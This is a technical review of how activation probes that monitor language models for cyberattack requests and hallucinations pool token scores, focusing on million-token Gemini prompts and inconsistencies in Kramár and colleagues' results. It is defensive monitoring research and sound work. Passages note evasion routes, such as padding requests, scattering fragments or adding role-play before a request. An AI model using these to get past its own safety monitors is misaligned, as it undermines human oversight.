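A probe with a neural network can apply the network to each token and then pool the results, or pool the activations and apply the network once. *Max-pooling Network Revisited* compared the two orders using hallucination detectors on all twelve combinations of three language models and four sets of short questions. Average answer length ranged from 6 to 35 tokens.

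When the detector pooled the raw activations first, max pooling did worse than mean pooling in nine of the twelve cases. When the network processed each token first, max pooling did better in all twelve. Processing tokens before pooling raised max pooling's AUROC by 0.7 to 5.7 points and changed mean pooling's by at most 0.2. For Llama-3.3-70B on one set of trivia questions, max pooling's AUROC rose from 0.880 to 0.937, while mean pooling's fell from 0.913 to 0.911.

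Max pooling takes the highest value across tokens for each dimension of the activation separately. If two tokens have activations (5, 0) and (0, 5), the result is (5, 5), which matches neither token. A network applied after pooling cannot recover whether the two values occurred in the same token. Max pooling also discards large negative values, which may be just as informative in a raw activation. A network that processes each token before pooling can turn a useful combination of values, including negative ones, into a single high number that the maximum keeps.

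MultiMax and Google's rolling attention probe avoid the problem because they process each token before pooling. A plain linear probe also avoids it if it scores the tokens before taking the maximum. The result matters most to developers who store activations for training. For a mean-pooled linear probe, they can store only the average activation for each input. Max and window pooling require every token's activation, which takes a lot of space for long inputs.

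### Training on long inputs

Another option is to keep attention pooling and train the probe on inputs as long as those it will score. Kramár and colleagues tried this, and the probe's overall error roughly matched that of their best designs trained on short prompts, but training cost 22 times as much.

Training on long prompts is harder because their activations take up so much memory. If each activation has 8,192 two-byte numbers, as in Llama-3.3-70B, one layer's activations for a million tokens take about 16 gigabytes, and a thousand such prompts take 16 terabytes. For short prompts, Kramár and colleagues could load the whole training set once and use all of it in each of 1,000 updates. The long prompts did not fit in the memory of Google's TPU chips, so the team had to keep moving data between the chips and the host computers.

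Their procedure for long inputs has four parts:

1. For each pass through the data, they spread the short and long examples over a series of loading batches, each small enough to fit in memory.
2. They divide each loading batch into smaller training batches. The probe then gets more updates per pass and needs fewer passes through the data.
3. They take loading batches from the different datasets in turn. Otherwise, the probe might see only short prompts for a while and then only long ones, and its weights would drift toward whatever it saw last.
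4. They use custom software to speed up loading, handle padding and prepare the next batch while the chips process the current one.

Examples in a batch usually have to be the same length, so shorter ones are padded. A 500-token prompt batched with a million-token one would be almost all padding. The software improvements increased utilization of the chips' computing capacity about fivefold.

Developers may accept using 22 times as much compute to train one final probe, but they rarely train only one. Kramár and colleagues trained each main design from 100 random starting points, and AlphaEvolve evaluated about 2,500 designs. Training those 2,500 designs on long inputs would take as much compute as about 55,000 short training runs. The team therefore prefers designs that work on long inputs after training on short ones.

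Developers can also avoid storing activations by recomputing them during training. Cunningham, Wei and colleagues recommend this because moving stored activations took longer than generating them again, and they could train several probes at once on each new batch of activations. Kramár and colleagues recommend storing activations on disk. They attribute the disagreement to the number of layers each probe reads, since Anthropic's reads all of them and Google's reads one. Storing activations from all 80 of Llama's layers for a million-token prompt would take 1.3 terabytes, compared with 16 gigabytes for one layer.

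### Labels for tokens and spans

If the training data identified the harmful tokens, a harmless opening would no longer be mislabelled as harmful. Such labels are hard to get. The training labels for Qwen3Guard-Stream, a safety model that checks each token, come from having a language model continue the text several times from every position. The share of unsafe continuations becomes the label, and another model checks it. The *SingProbe Technical Report* criticises the amount of computation this takes. With ten continuations per position, a single 3,000-token response would need 30,000 generated texts.

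Wei, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *ADTGuard*, derive token labels from the detector's own earlier scores. In the first pass through the data, every token in a harmful response has the label 1. After each pass, they look at where the predicted risk rose, ignore the falls, and divide each rise by the total. Adding these up from the start of the response gives a curve cₜ that climbs from 0 to 1. The new target for each token is

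qₜ = β + (1 − β)·cₜ

where β shrinks from pass to pass. For example, if the predicted risk over five tokens was 0, 0, 0.1, 0.7 and 0.6, the curve is 0, 0, 0.14, 1 and 1. With β = 0.5, the targets are 0.5, 0.5, 0.57, 1 and 1. The targets for benign responses are always 0.

The detector matched or beat existing safeguards on several safety benchmarks. But learning from its own scores can reinforce a mistake. If it reacts to the word "virus" in the first pass, its new training targets will also rise at that word. Small random rises also add up over long inputs. If the predictions vary independently by about 0.01 from token to token, the random rises over 4,000 tokens total about 23, while a real jump from 0 to 0.9 adds only 0.9. Wei and colleagues penalise falls in predicted risk, which should reduce this variation, but they trained on at most 4,096 tokens. Over a million tokens, even much smaller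 variations could add up to more than the jump.

Human or automated labels for spans can also be imprecise. *Real-Time Detection of Hallucinated Entities in Long-Form Generation* (2025) trains probes on text with marked factual errors. A marked span such as "born in 2002" may be wrong only in its last digits, so treating every token in it as an error gives the probe some wrong labels. The paper combines a loss on each token with a loss on the highest score in each span. Training begins with the token loss, which gives many tokens a steady gradient, and gradually shifts to the span loss. The span loss requires only one high score in a false span but low scores throughout a correct one.

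Even with better token labels, a detector's token scores still need to be pooled. When *NExT-Guard* (2026) compares streaming safeguards, including Qwen3Guard-Stream, it counts a response as unsafe if the safeguard triggers at any point. This is max pooling, which produces more false alarms as responses get longer, however the developer trained the detector.

Span labels could nevertheless allow long-context training with far less memory. Kramár and colleagues inserted harmful requests into code repositories themselves, so they knew exactly where each request was. With a separate label for each token, a developer could train on the request and a random sample of the surrounding code, without loading all million activations at once. An attention probe with one label per input can't be trained this way, because its attention weights depend on every token. No published work appears to have tested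 this approach on a harm probe. Developers would also have to decide how to label harmless code that follows the request, since those tokens' activations may still reflect the request.

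## How the pooling rules compared on million-token prompts to Gemini

In January 2026, Kramár and colleagues compared thirteen pooled probes and three prompted language models on inputs of up to about a million tokens. No other published comparison appears to use inputs nearly that long. *When Do Model Internals Help?* (2026), for example, compares mean, last-token, rolling and attention pooling on Alibaba's open-weight Qwen2.5-32B, but cuts inputs off at 1,536 tokens.

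The Gemini results largely match the arithmetic in the previous sections. Averages missed the attacks, maxima caused false alarms, and short windows kept both kinds of error low. The paper also has several inconsistencies, one of which changes the ranking of the designs.

### How the test worked

The probes use activations from Gemini 2.5 Flash to classify a prompt as benign or as a request for help with a cyberattack. The 3,175 training examples included no long prompts. The team trained 100 probes for each main design and kept the one that did best on validation data.

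The final test used nine sets of prompts. Four were benign:

- short, ordinary coding requests
- short security questions that resemble attacks, such as how the 2017 Equifax breach worked
- multi-turn conversations about security that never become harmful
- long coding prompts

Five contained attacks:

- short attacks
- long attacks
- conversations that start harmlessly and escalate
- short attacks combined with known jailbreaks
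- short attacks that Gemini 2.5 Pro had rewritten as part of a story

Kramár and colleagues built the long benign prompts, which averaged over 900,000 tokens, by having Gemini recall GitHub repositories related to coding requests from the short test set. They kept the repositories with permissive licences and put the code before or after the request. They built the long attacks in a similar way, putting the harmful request before all the code, after all of it or just before the last repository. They give no average length for the attacks.

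They combined the errors into a weighted average. They describe weights of 50 for the FPR on ordinary benign prompts, 5 for the FNR on each attack set, and 2 for the FPR on each set of hard negatives (the benign security material). For each probe, they chose the threshold that minimised this average on the validation data. That data contained only short prompts, according to their overview of the datasets, so the thresholds took no account of length.

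An appendix repeats the comparison with a weight of 1 for missed attacks instead of 5. Kramár and colleagues used that weighting first but dropped it because the probes missed too many attacks. The repeat gives a second pair of error rates for most designs, usually at a stricter threshold. The weights also affect which of the 100 probes has the lowest validation error, so the two pairs may come from different training runs.

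### Error rates on the long prompts

| Classifier | Long attacks missed | Long benign prompts flagged | Missed, second weighting | Flagged, second weighting |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mean-pooled linear probe | 99.13% | 0.5% | 100% | 0.0% |
| Attention | 87.88% | 0.0% | 92.21% | 0.0% |
| EMA | 1.73% | 13.55% | 4.76% | 4.19% |
| MultiMax, ten heads | 0.4% | 7.76% | 3.90% | 3.33% |
| MultiMax, twenty heads | 0.0% | 82.14% | 0.87% | 23.40% |
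| Attention in training, MultiMax in use | 0.0% | 43.97% | 2.16% | 3.82% |
| Rolling attention | 3.03% | 1.23% | 9.96% | 0.37% |
| Rolling attention in training, MultiMax in use | 1.73% | 1.85% | 4.76% | 0.49% |
| AlphaEvolve, final design | 4.76% | 1.72% | 30.30% | 0.25% |
| AlphaEvolve, early design | 7.79% | 1.11% | 8.23% | 0.37% |
| Attention, trained on long prompts | 1.34% | 1.17% | – | – |
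| Gemini 2.5 Flash, prompted | 6.06% | 0.7% | same | same |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro, prompted | 13.42% | 0.2% | same | same |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite, prompted | 55.41% | 0.2% | same | same |

The mean-pooled probe missed only 14% of short attacks, so its training had worked reasonably well, but dilution made it miss 99% of long ones. The attention probe missed 10% of short attacks and 88% of long ones, as expected for softmax weights learned on short prompts.

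The attention probe flagged no long benign prompts under either weighting, contrary to the paper's remark about overtriggering, so its threshold was evidently too high for them. A lower threshold would have caught more attacks, but how much the probe could have improved is unknown because the paper gives only one pair of error rates per weighting and no AUROC for long prompts.

Pooling with an EMA instead of a plain average cut the miss rate from 99% to under 2% but raised the false alarm rate from 0.5% to 13.55%. The EMA probe's false alarm rate on short coding requests was 1.01%, about a thirteenth of its rate on the long prompts.

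This is a much smaller increase than independent errors would cause. If a long prompt gave a probe as many independent chances for a false alarm as m short ones, the long FPR would be

1 − (1 − short FPR)^m

The value of m is 14 for the EMA probe, roughly 27 for the ten-head MultiMax probe and about 150 for the twenty-head version. The paper doesn't report the average length of the short benign prompts, but a 900,000-token prompt is probably hundreds of times as long. High scores therefore seem to cluster, either within passages or in a few unusual repositories.

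Training with attention and then switching to MultiMax caught every long attack but flagged 44% of the long benign prompts. During attention training, a low weight can hide a wrongly high token score, as with "jammer". MultiMax discards the weights, so these errors reappear. The stricter threshold from the second weighting reduced false alarms to 3.8% while missing only 2.2% of attacks.

Switching to MultiMax after training with ten-token windows reduced accuracy much less. Within a window, softmax can reduce a wrong score's weight only by shifting it to the other nine tokens, so training has to correct more of the scores themselves. With ten heads, the switched probe missed 1.73% of long attacks and flagged 1.85% of benign prompts. With twenty heads, it missed none but flagged 6.53% of benign prompts.

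The rolling attention probe missed 3.03% of attacks and flagged 1.23% of benign prompts. Its advantage goes beyond the choice of threshold, because the stricter MultiMax probe missed slightly more attacks and still flagged 3.33% of benign prompts. The stricter EMA probe was also worse on both measures, missing 4.76% and flagging 4.19%. The rolling probe's FPR was 0.7% on short coding requests, and the long benign prompts contain requests from the same set. If the requests' own scores changed little in the long prompts, the 900,000 tokens of code added only about half a percentage point to the FPR.

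The final AlphaEvolve design gave similar results under the main weighting, but under the second weighting its miss rate rose from 5% to 30%, compared with 10% for the rolling probe. This would happen if many long attacks score only slightly above the design's usual threshold.

Training the attention probe on long prompts nearly eliminated its misses, at 22 times the training cost.

### The prompted Gemini models

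For comparison, the team asked three Gemini models to classify each prompt. The models give a verdict directly, so there is no threshold to set. The team also tried eight other instructions on short prompts, but those that reduced misses increased false alarms, and vice versa.

Flash and Pro missed long attacks no more often than short ones. Flash missed 8.6% of the short attacks and 6.1% of the long ones, and Pro missed 16.0% and 13.4%. Flash Lite, the smallest of the three, missed 11.4% of the short attacks and 55.4% of the long ones.

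Dilution inside the model may explain Flash Lite's result. A language model's attention layers also use softmax weights. In six safety classifiers, *LongGuard* measured how much attention a short unsafe passage received from the last token of the input, where the model forms its verdict. As the filler around the passage grew, attention shifted from the passage to the filler. When the input was lengthened by repeating the unsafe passage instead, the passage received more attention at 32,000 tokens than at about 250.

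Those measurements used inputs far shorter than a million tokens and didn't include Gemini. They also don't explain why Flash and Pro held up. Larger models may have some attention heads with sharp enough weights, or may have had more training on long inputs. Replacing a probe with a small prompted model doesn't by itself solve the long-context problem, since Flash Lite missed about eighteen times as many long attacks as the rolling probe.

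### How many long attacks there were

An appendix lists 1,718 long attacks in the test set, but the published miss rates imply 231. Every rate is a multiple of 1/231 except the one for the attention probe trained on long prompts. For example, 3.03% is 7 out of 231, and 99.13% is 229 out of 231.

The paper explains part of the gap. The team started with 2,147 long attacks, which the appendix divides into 429 for validation and 1,718 for testing. They then found that 1,711 of the 2,147 contained requests that also appeared in the training data. They were right to remove these, but that leaves 436, and the paper doesn't account for the other 205. The fourth version of the paper has the same figures.

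The other attack sets have similar mismatches. The rates for short attacks fit a set of 431 prompts, but the appendix lists 918. The rates for multi-turn attacks fit 259 conversations rather than the listed 320. Only the rates for long benign prompts fit the listed size, which is 812.

The rolling probe missed 3.03% of the 231 attacks, with a 95% confidence interval of about 1.2% to 6.1%. The AlphaEvolve probe missed only four more, too small a difference to show which probe is better. The attention probe missed 203, and the gap between it and the other two is far too large to be chance.

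Even these intervals may be too narrow. Since 231 is three times 77, the test may consist of 77 requests that each appear in all three positions. If so, a probe that fails on one copy of a request may well fail on the other two, and the test contains much less information than 231 separate requests would. The paper also doesn't report results by position. Those would be useful because the code can't affect the activations on a request at the start of a prompt, but it can affect those on a request at the end, which follows hundreds of thousands of tokens of code.

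The attention probe trained on long prompts seems to have been tested on different data, because its miss rate of 1.34% isn't a multiple of 1/231 and its FPR of 1.17% isn't a multiple of 1/812. According to the list of author contributions, the person who ran the other final probe evaluations didn't run this one. Kramár and colleagues use the comparison to argue that a better design can replace long-context training. This is still plausible, since both approaches keep both errors low, but small differences between them mean little.

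A more basic problem is that the attacks and the benign requests may be surrounded by different kinds of code. If the procedure for long attacks also picked repositories related to the request, many of the attacks sit among security tools and the benign requests among ordinary code. A probe that takes maxima could then flag a long attack because of an exploit script in a repository, while missing the request itself. The mean-pooled scores stayed low, so the code as a whole can't have looked very harmful to the probe, but one high-scoring passage is enough to raise a maximum.

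The test had no long hard negatives, such as a harmless question about a repository of penetration-testing tools. Adding some would show whether the probes detect the request or the text around it. It would also measure how often the probes flag legitimate security engineers, the users most likely to get false alarms because they paste that kind of code into Gemini.

### The combined error doesn't match its stated weights

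Kramár and colleagues rank the classifiers by the combined error over all nine test sets. With their stated weights, the two sets of ordinary benign prompts count 50 each, the two sets of hard negatives 2 each and the five attack sets 5 each, for a total of 129. For Gemini 2.5 Flash, the calculation is:

- ordinary benign prompts: 50 × (0.25 + 0.74) = 49.5
- hard negatives: 2 × (14.09 + 19.67) = 67.5
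- attacks: 5 × (8.58 + 6.06 + 13.51 + 8.74 + 20.65) = 287.7

The sum is 404.7, and dividing by 129 gives an error of 3.14%. The published figure is 2.04%.

Giving each attack set a weight of 2 instead of 5 reproduces the published number exactly. It also reproduces the other fifteen combined errors in the main results to within rounding. The results for the second weighting fit a weight of 0.4 instead of the stated 1. Both weights are two-fifths of the stated ones, as if the five attack sets together counted as two. The paper doesn't mention this adjustment, which could be a coding error or a deliberate choice.

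| Classifier | Published error | Error with the stated weights |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 2.04% | 3.14% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 2.21% | 4.16% |
| Attention, trained on long prompts | 2.38% | 3.93% |
| Rolling attention in training, MultiMax in use | 2.50% | 3.55% |
| AlphaEvolve, final design | 2.53% | 4.20% |
| Rolling attention | 2.64% | 4.24% |
| Attention | 3.53% | 7.28% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite | 3.71% | 6.69% |
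| MultiMax, ten heads | 5.35% | 6.97% |
| Mean-pooled linear probe | 6.18% | 12.31% |
| EMA | 8.63% | 8.45% |

The stated weights change some of the rankings. The EMA probe moves ahead of the mean-pooled probe, the attention probe falls behind both Flash Lite and MultiMax, and the rolling probe that switches to MultiMax overtakes Gemini 2.5 Pro. Kramár and colleagues write that this rolling probe outperforms all the language models, but Flash has a lower error in both columns. Their main conclusion still holds, because with either set of weights the rolling and AlphaEvolve probes beat the older designs trained on short prompts.

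Because of the second weighting, an attention probe that misses 92% of long attacks has the same published error, 0.94%, as Gemini 2.5 Pro, which misses 13%. At an effective weight of 0.4, missing every long attack raises the error no more than flagging an extra 0.8% of long benign prompts, so the probe makes up for its misses by flagging almost no benign traffic. With the stated weight of 1, the errors are 2.12% for the probe and 1.44% for Pro.

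A heavy penalty for false alarms is reasonable when attacks are rare. But a single weighted average of error rates can hide a probe's near-total failure on one kind of input, such as long prompts, and an attacker who discovers that failure can make every request long. It is therefore safer to choose a pooling rule by its separate error rates than by the weighted average.

### Differences between training runs

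Since each design had 100 training runs, the results also show how much depends on the random starting weights. The table gives published combined errors, with attack sets weighted as in the main results:

| Design | Median run | Run chosen on validation data | Best run in hindsight |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rolling attention | 2.7% | 2.6% | 2.2% |
| Rolling attention in training, MultiMax in use | 3.1% | 2.5% | 1.9% |
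| AlphaEvolve, final design | 2.9% | 2.5% | 1.7% |
| Attention | 3.8% | 3.5% | 1.8% |
| MultiMax, ten heads | 7.6% | 5.4% | 2.9% |
| Mean-pooled linear probe | 6.4% | 6.2% | 6.1% |
| EMA | 8.4% | 8.6% | 4.7% |

Choosing a run on validation data lowered the error by 0.8 percentage points on average, though the median gain was only 0.3. Switching from the mean-pooled probe to the rolling one lowered the median run's error by 3.7 points. Kramár and colleagues reasonably recommend improving the design before adding more runs. The version of the rolling probe that switches to MultiMax had a slightly lower error than the plain one, but its results were much less certain, so they used the plain one in their later experiments.

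The mean-pooled probe's error barely varies between training runs, as one would expect if the pooling rule itself causes the misses. More surprisingly, some runs of the attention probe seem to have done well on long attacks. Missing 88% of these attacks adds about 1.5 points to the combined error, so a run with a total error of 1.8% almost certainly missed far fewer. Some starting points apparently led to attention weights sharp enough for a million tokens, even with short training data. The team could not identify those runs using only short validation prompts. Even a few dozen long attacks in the validation set might have allowed them to find one, with much less compute than long-context training.

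To check which differences are real, the team repeatedly resampled the 100 training runs of each design and each time picked the run that did best on validation data. The rolling probe beat the ordinary attention probe in more than 99.6% of these comparisons, but it beat the AlphaEvolve probe in only 51%. This method accounts for random variation in training but not for the uncertainty from having only 231 long attacks, because the test prompts stay fixed.

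### Short public datasets

In Kramár and colleagues' tests with Gemma 2 9B on public datasets, where training and test data matched, no method did better than attention pooling. Its median AUROC was 0.9834, compared with 0.9833 for the final AlphaEvolve design and 0.979 for both the rolling probe and MultiMax.

The design that missed 88% of long attacks ranks first on these texts, so a developer who used this benchmark to choose a pooling rule would have chosen one that fails on long prompts to Gemini.

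The margins between designs are too small to support a ranking. Most of the designs score 0.97 or higher on most of the datasets, and the best of 100 runs typically beats the median run by 0.5 to 1.5 percentage points. The paper's results are also inconsistent. The text describes twelve datasets and ranks AlphaEvolve narrowly first, with a median of 0.975, while the table has nine datasets and ranks attention first. Another appendix lists a median of 0.933 for the attention probe.

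The mean-pooled and EMA probes tested on Gemini may have been poorly trained. On the public datasets, the team's linear probe had a median AUROC of 0.81, compared with 0.95 for ordinary logistic regression, which is also a linear classifier. They think their learning rate and other training settings suited probes with at least ten times as many parameters, and they may have used the same settings on Gemini. Poor training can't explain why the mean-pooled probe caught 86% of short attacks and 1% of long ones. However, it could explain some of the EMA probe's false alarms, which included 75% of the harmless conversations about security, so a well-trained EMA probe might come closer to the rolling probe than it does in the published figures.

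## Setting the threshold and testing at full length

With a threshold set on short prompts, the twenty-head MultiMax probe on Gemini flagged 1.1% of short coding requests and 82% of long prompts built from the same set of requests. A few dozen long benign inputs would have revealed the problem. Kramár and colleagues list 202 such inputs in a validation split but apparently didn't use them to set thresholds. At its false-positive rate of 13.55%, the EMA probe would have flagged about 27 of them.

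### Comparing benign scores across lengths

Before choosing a threshold, a developer should group benign inputs by length, such as 1,000 to 10,000 tokens and 10,000 to 100,000, and plot the pooled scores for each group. A threshold chosen on short inputs carries over to longer ones only if the groups have similar upper tails, since only the highest benign scores cause false alarms. Groups with the same median can still have very different top percentiles.

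How the false-alarm rate changes with length depends on the pooling rule. Maximum scores rise with length, which increases false alarms, while average scores vary less, which can make false alarms rarer. For example, the mean-pooled probe on Gemini flagged 1.05% of short coding requests and 0.5% of long ones.

Long inputs may also differ from short ones in content, because they more often contain pasted repositories than chat. To separate the effects of length and content, the developer can cut the long inputs into short pieces and score each piece on its own. If the pieces score like ordinary short inputs, length is the more likely cause of the mismatch. If many pieces score high, the content itself is raising the scores, and a threshold based on length would be a crude fix.

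### Choosing a threshold when the bands disagree

The table compares three policies for max pooling in the worked example. The last two columns show how often each one flags an input with a milder harmful span, whose 50 token scores average +1 instead of +4:

| Policy | Threshold | FPR at 1,000 tokens | FPR at 1,000,000 | Mild harm flagged at 1,000 | Mild harm flagged at 1,000,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
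| One threshold, set on the longest inputs | 3.61 | 0.001% | 1% | 20% | 21% |
| Threshold that rises with length | 2.26 to 3.61 | 1% | 1% | over 99% | 21% |
| Budget of one alarm per ten million tokens | 3.20 | 0.01% | 9.5% | 50% | 55% |

A single threshold set on the longest traffic is simple, and an attacker gains nothing by padding a request. But it's much higher than short inputs need. If most traffic is short, the probe misses a lot of mild harm to prevent false alarms on a few very long prompts.

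A threshold that rises with length avoids this. In the example, it rises by 0.4 to 0.5 for each tenfold increase in length, so a smooth curve fitted to the bands would work and would avoid sudden jumps at their edges. Attackers can pad a request to get the more lenient threshold, but this only brings their chances of evading detection to what the single strict threshold would have given them at any length. The policy needs enough benign data in every band.

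The threshold also needs to account for repeated checks if the probe runs continuously as a conversation grows. If each check uses the threshold that gives a 1% false positive rate at the current length, a benign conversation that grows from 1,000 to 1,000,000 tokens has about a 7.6% chance of causing an alarm at some point, because the 1% applies to each check separately.

An alarm budget limits false alarms per window, or per token, instead of per input. With max or window pooling, this also produces one fixed threshold, but the developer chooses it based on the total number of alarms the system can handle. Padding doesn't help the attacker, and each alarm identifies a passage to examine. But people with long inputs get far more alarms. That's reasonable if an alarm only sends the flagged passage to a classifier that uses more compute, but hard to justify if it blocks the user.

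One remedy tested in *LongGuard* has no false-positive budget. It splits the input into chunks of 64 to 512 words, runs a safety classifier on each and flags the input if any chunk looks unsafe. Averaged over six classifiers, this raised the F1 score for unsafe inputs, which combines precision and recall, from 65% to 82%, but it also raised the false positive rate (FPR) from 16.9% to 29.4%. An input of 32,768 words contains 128 chunks of 256 words. If errors are independent across chunks, keeping the FPR for the whole input at 1% would require an FPR of about 0.008% per chunk.

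*LongGuard* also chose the chunk size separately for each length band. This improved the average over five benchmarks by only half a point compared with using one size for all inputs. Chunk size is not a threshold, so the result is weak evidence about rising thresholds, but it is a reason to check that a length-specific setting improves results enough to justify the added complexity.

The rising threshold seems the best of the three for a probe that blocks requests by itself, because it keeps the FPR the same for everyone without giving up detection on short inputs. The alarm budget fits better when the probe only selects passages for a second check.

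### Inserting the same span at different lengths

Benign scores reveal only false alarms. To measure misses, the developer can insert harmful spans into benign documents of increasing length:

1. Collect harmful spans that the probe catches on their own, including some that only just exceed the threshold. Very obvious spans may stay above it at every length and reveal nothing.
2. Choose benign documents of about 1,000, 10,000, 100,000 and 1,000,000 tokens that resemble real traffic.
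3. Insert every span at the start, middle and end of documents of each length.
4. Score each document without the span, and again with a harmless span of similar length and subject.
5. Plot the share of spans detected against length, with one curve for each position.

Scoring each document alone shows whether the probe would have flagged it without the attack.

Using the same spans at every length also allows a span-by-span comparison. A probe that catches 90 of 100 spans at both lengths may miss a different ten at each. According to the subtitle of the 2026 paper *The Illusion of Robustness*, aggregate accuracy hides changes in language models' individual predictions when irrelevant context is present.

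The position of harmful text in the input can strongly affect detection. In *LongGuard*, the classifiers detected unsafe prompts at the start or end of the input more often than those in between, and the gap grew from 7 percentage points at 256 words to 31 at 16,384. At 32,768 words, detection at the end also fell, from 55% to 31%. In *Evaluating the Sensitivity of LLMs to Harmful Contents in Long Input*, Ghorbanpour and Fraser (2025) mixed hateful, offensive or toxic sentences with harmless ones in prompts of 600 to 6,000 tokens. They asked three language models to list the harmful sentences. The models missed more as the prompts grew, and generally did best on sentences at the beginning.

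Those classifiers generate a verdict after reading the whole input, so a probe that scores every token may produce different curves. The Gemini test doesn't show whether it does, because the paper doesn't report results by position.

The choice of filler document also affects detection. When *LongGuard* used source code as filler, the average detection rate of six classifiers fell from 84% at 256 words to 49% at 32,768. With real chat conversations, it fell from 69% to 27%. Detection was 2 to 4 points higher with filler on the same topic as the harmful sample than with random filler.

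*LongGuard* removed any filler passage that a set of safety classifiers had marked unsafe. This keeps the labels accurate in a test for missed harm, but it would spoil a test for false alarms because it removes the passages that cause them. A developer should therefore measure the FPR on benign documents that no classifier has filtered.

Inserting one span also can't show how a probe handles harm spread over a long input. *Do Reasoning LLMs Refuse What They Infer in Long Contexts?* (2026) tested whether models respond safely to a harmful objective when it is stated word for word and when they have to piece it together from fragments. With the stated objective, the models responded safely 100% of the time without filler and 95% of the time with 64,000 tokens of it. With fragments, the rate was 55% without filler and 42% with it. These results are about refusals, but fragments are probably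 hard for a probe too, since no single fragment needs to look harmful. A second version of the insertion test could split each request into several parts and scatter them.

### Finding the cause of a miss

When the probe catches a span alone but misses it in a long document, the developer should compare the span's token scores in the two cases:

| Span's token scores in the document | Pooled score | Likely cause | Remedy |
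|---|---|---|---|
| Same as alone | Lower | Dilution | A different pooling rule |
| Same as alone | Same | A higher threshold for long inputs | Better separation of harmful and benign scores |
| Lower than alone | Lower | Representation shift | Training on long inputs, or activations from another layer |

Representation shift means the model computes different activations for the same tokens because the surrounding text has changed. If harmful tokens now score like benign ones, no pooling rule can recover the difference. The developer should also check the benign tokens, because if all scores have dropped by the same amount, the gap between harmful and benign tokens is intact and a lower threshold can fix the problem.

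The position of a harmful span helps to distinguish the causes of missed detections. Later text can't change the activations of a span at the very start, so if detection there falls with length, the cause must be the pooling rule or the threshold. A span at the end can be affected by both dilution and representation shift. If the probe detects spans at the start but misses the same spans at the end of equally long documents, representation shift is the likely reason, at least for pooling rules that ignore position, such as the mean or maximum.

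Both causes can be present at once. To tell which one matters, the developer can replace the span's token scores in the document with the scores it got alone, then pool again. Suppose the span in the worked example averages +4 alone but only +1 inside a 1,000-token document, and the threshold for mean pooling is −1.8. The pooled score is −1.85, so the probe misses the span. Restoring the original scores raises it to −1.70, above the threshold, so the shift in token scores caused the miss. At 100,000 tokens, the same substitution raises the pooled score only from −1.9985 to −1.997, so dilution would have caused a miss even without the shift. For attention pooling, the developer also has to restore the span's original query scores, because they come from the activations too.

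Kukreja, Gupta and colleagues (2026) used a similar substitution on language models in *The Intrusion Pathway*. They put an irrelevant sentence of about 12 tokens, or a paragraph of about 100, before simple factual prompts. In a prompt about the capital of Germany, the information they measured at the word "Germany" stayed effectively unchanged, yet the models' accuracy fell. When they replaced the activation at the last token with the one from the prompt without the irrelevant text, the models recovered 97.6% of the lost accuracy, on average over four tasks.

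This is encouraging for probes that score every token but a bad sign for probes that read only the last one, because a passage's own activations can keep their information even when the last token's activation has changed. But the added text was only 100 tokens long, and the prompts concerned facts rather than harm.

*Linear representations in language models can change dramatically over a conversation* (Lampinen, Li and colleagues, 2026) reports much larger changes. The researchers trained a linear classifier on Google's Gemma 3 27B to separate true from false answers to yes-or-no questions, then applied it to the same questions after various conversations. Answers to general science questions kept roughly the same scores. But after a conversation about whether the model was conscious, the scores for questions on that topic reversed, and the classifier scored false answers as true. Replaying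 a conversation from a different model had the same effect, while a story clearly presented as science fiction had a much weaker one.

The content of the earlier text therefore seems to matter more than its length. A direction for ethics also reversed after an instruction to give the opposite of every real answer. Lampinen and colleagues didn't test a harm probe, but their results suggest that role-play before a request could lower the request's token scores in a way that neutral code would not. The insertion test should include some conversations with role-play before the request.

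Length itself also appears to reduce detection. When *LongGuard* removed dilution by repeating the unsafe sample, detection by the fifteen classifiers still fell from 85% to 68% between 256 and 32,768 words. With benign filler, it fell from 76% to 25%. If the two effects add up, length accounts for about a third of the 51 points lost and dilution for the rest, though this split is only approximate because repeated text is unusual. *Context Length Alone Hurts LLM Performance Despite Perfect Retrieval* (2025) reports that five language models did 13.9% to 85% worse on longer inputs even when they could find all the relevant information. The drop was similar when that information came right before the question.

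None of these studies measures how a harm probe's token scores on a fixed span change as the context grows to a million tokens, and apparently no one has published such a measurement. Developers who run the insertion test could make it with almost no extra work by saving the token scores.

### How many inputs the test needs

If the true FPR is r, a test of N independent benign inputs produces no false alarms with probability (1 − r)ᴺ. Setting this to 5% gives the highest rate that is still compatible with a clean result at 95% confidence:

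r = 1 − 0.05^(1/N) ≈ 3/N

The attention probe on Gemini flagged none of 812 long benign prompts, which shows only that its FPR on such prompts is below about 0.37%. To show that the rate is below 0.05%, a test would need about 6,000 prompts with no false alarms, or about 9,500 with one. At 900,000 tokens each, 6,000 prompts contain 5.4 billion tokens.

Kramár and colleagues calculate the error bars for Gemini 2.5 Flash from the variance formula p(1 − p)/n, where p is the observed error rate and n is the number of test inputs. This formula works badly for rare errors. For the attention probe's result, it would give an FPR of exactly 0% with no uncertainty. An exact binomial interval avoids this problem. For the rolling probe's seven misses in 231 attacks, that interval is roughly 1% to 6%.

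These calculations treat every input as independent. If the 231 attacks are three copies each of 77 requests, the result may be no more informative than two misses in 77, which is compatible with a miss rate from 0.3% to 9%. Benign prompts that share a repository are not independent either. When estimating uncertainty, a developer should therefore resample whole requests or repositories, not single prompts or windows.

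A large drop in the detection rate takes far fewer inputs to find. With about 75 spans per condition, a test has an 80% chance of detecting a drop from 95% to 80%. Four lengths and three positions make 12 conditions, so the test needs 900 inputs and about 250 million tokens, a twentieth of what the FPR test needs. Distinguishing a 3% miss rate from a 5% one would take about 1,500 attacks per probe if each probe had its own set, though testing both probes on the same attacks can reduce that number.

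### Summary figures that hide a long-context failure

An AUROC over inputs of all lengths can be high even if the probe fails completely on long ones. Suppose 10% of the attacks in a test set are long. If every short attack scores above every benign input, and the long attacks have the same score distribution as the benign inputs, the AUROC is 0.9 × 1 + 0.1 × 0.5 = 0.95.

A mixture of lengths can also make a useless probe look excellent. Suppose all the attacks have a million tokens, all the benign inputs have 1,000, and the token scores are random numbers unrelated to harm. With max pooling, the longer input has the higher score 99.9% of the time because it contains 99.9% of the tokens in each pair. The AUROC is therefore 0.999, even though the pooled scores differ only because of length.

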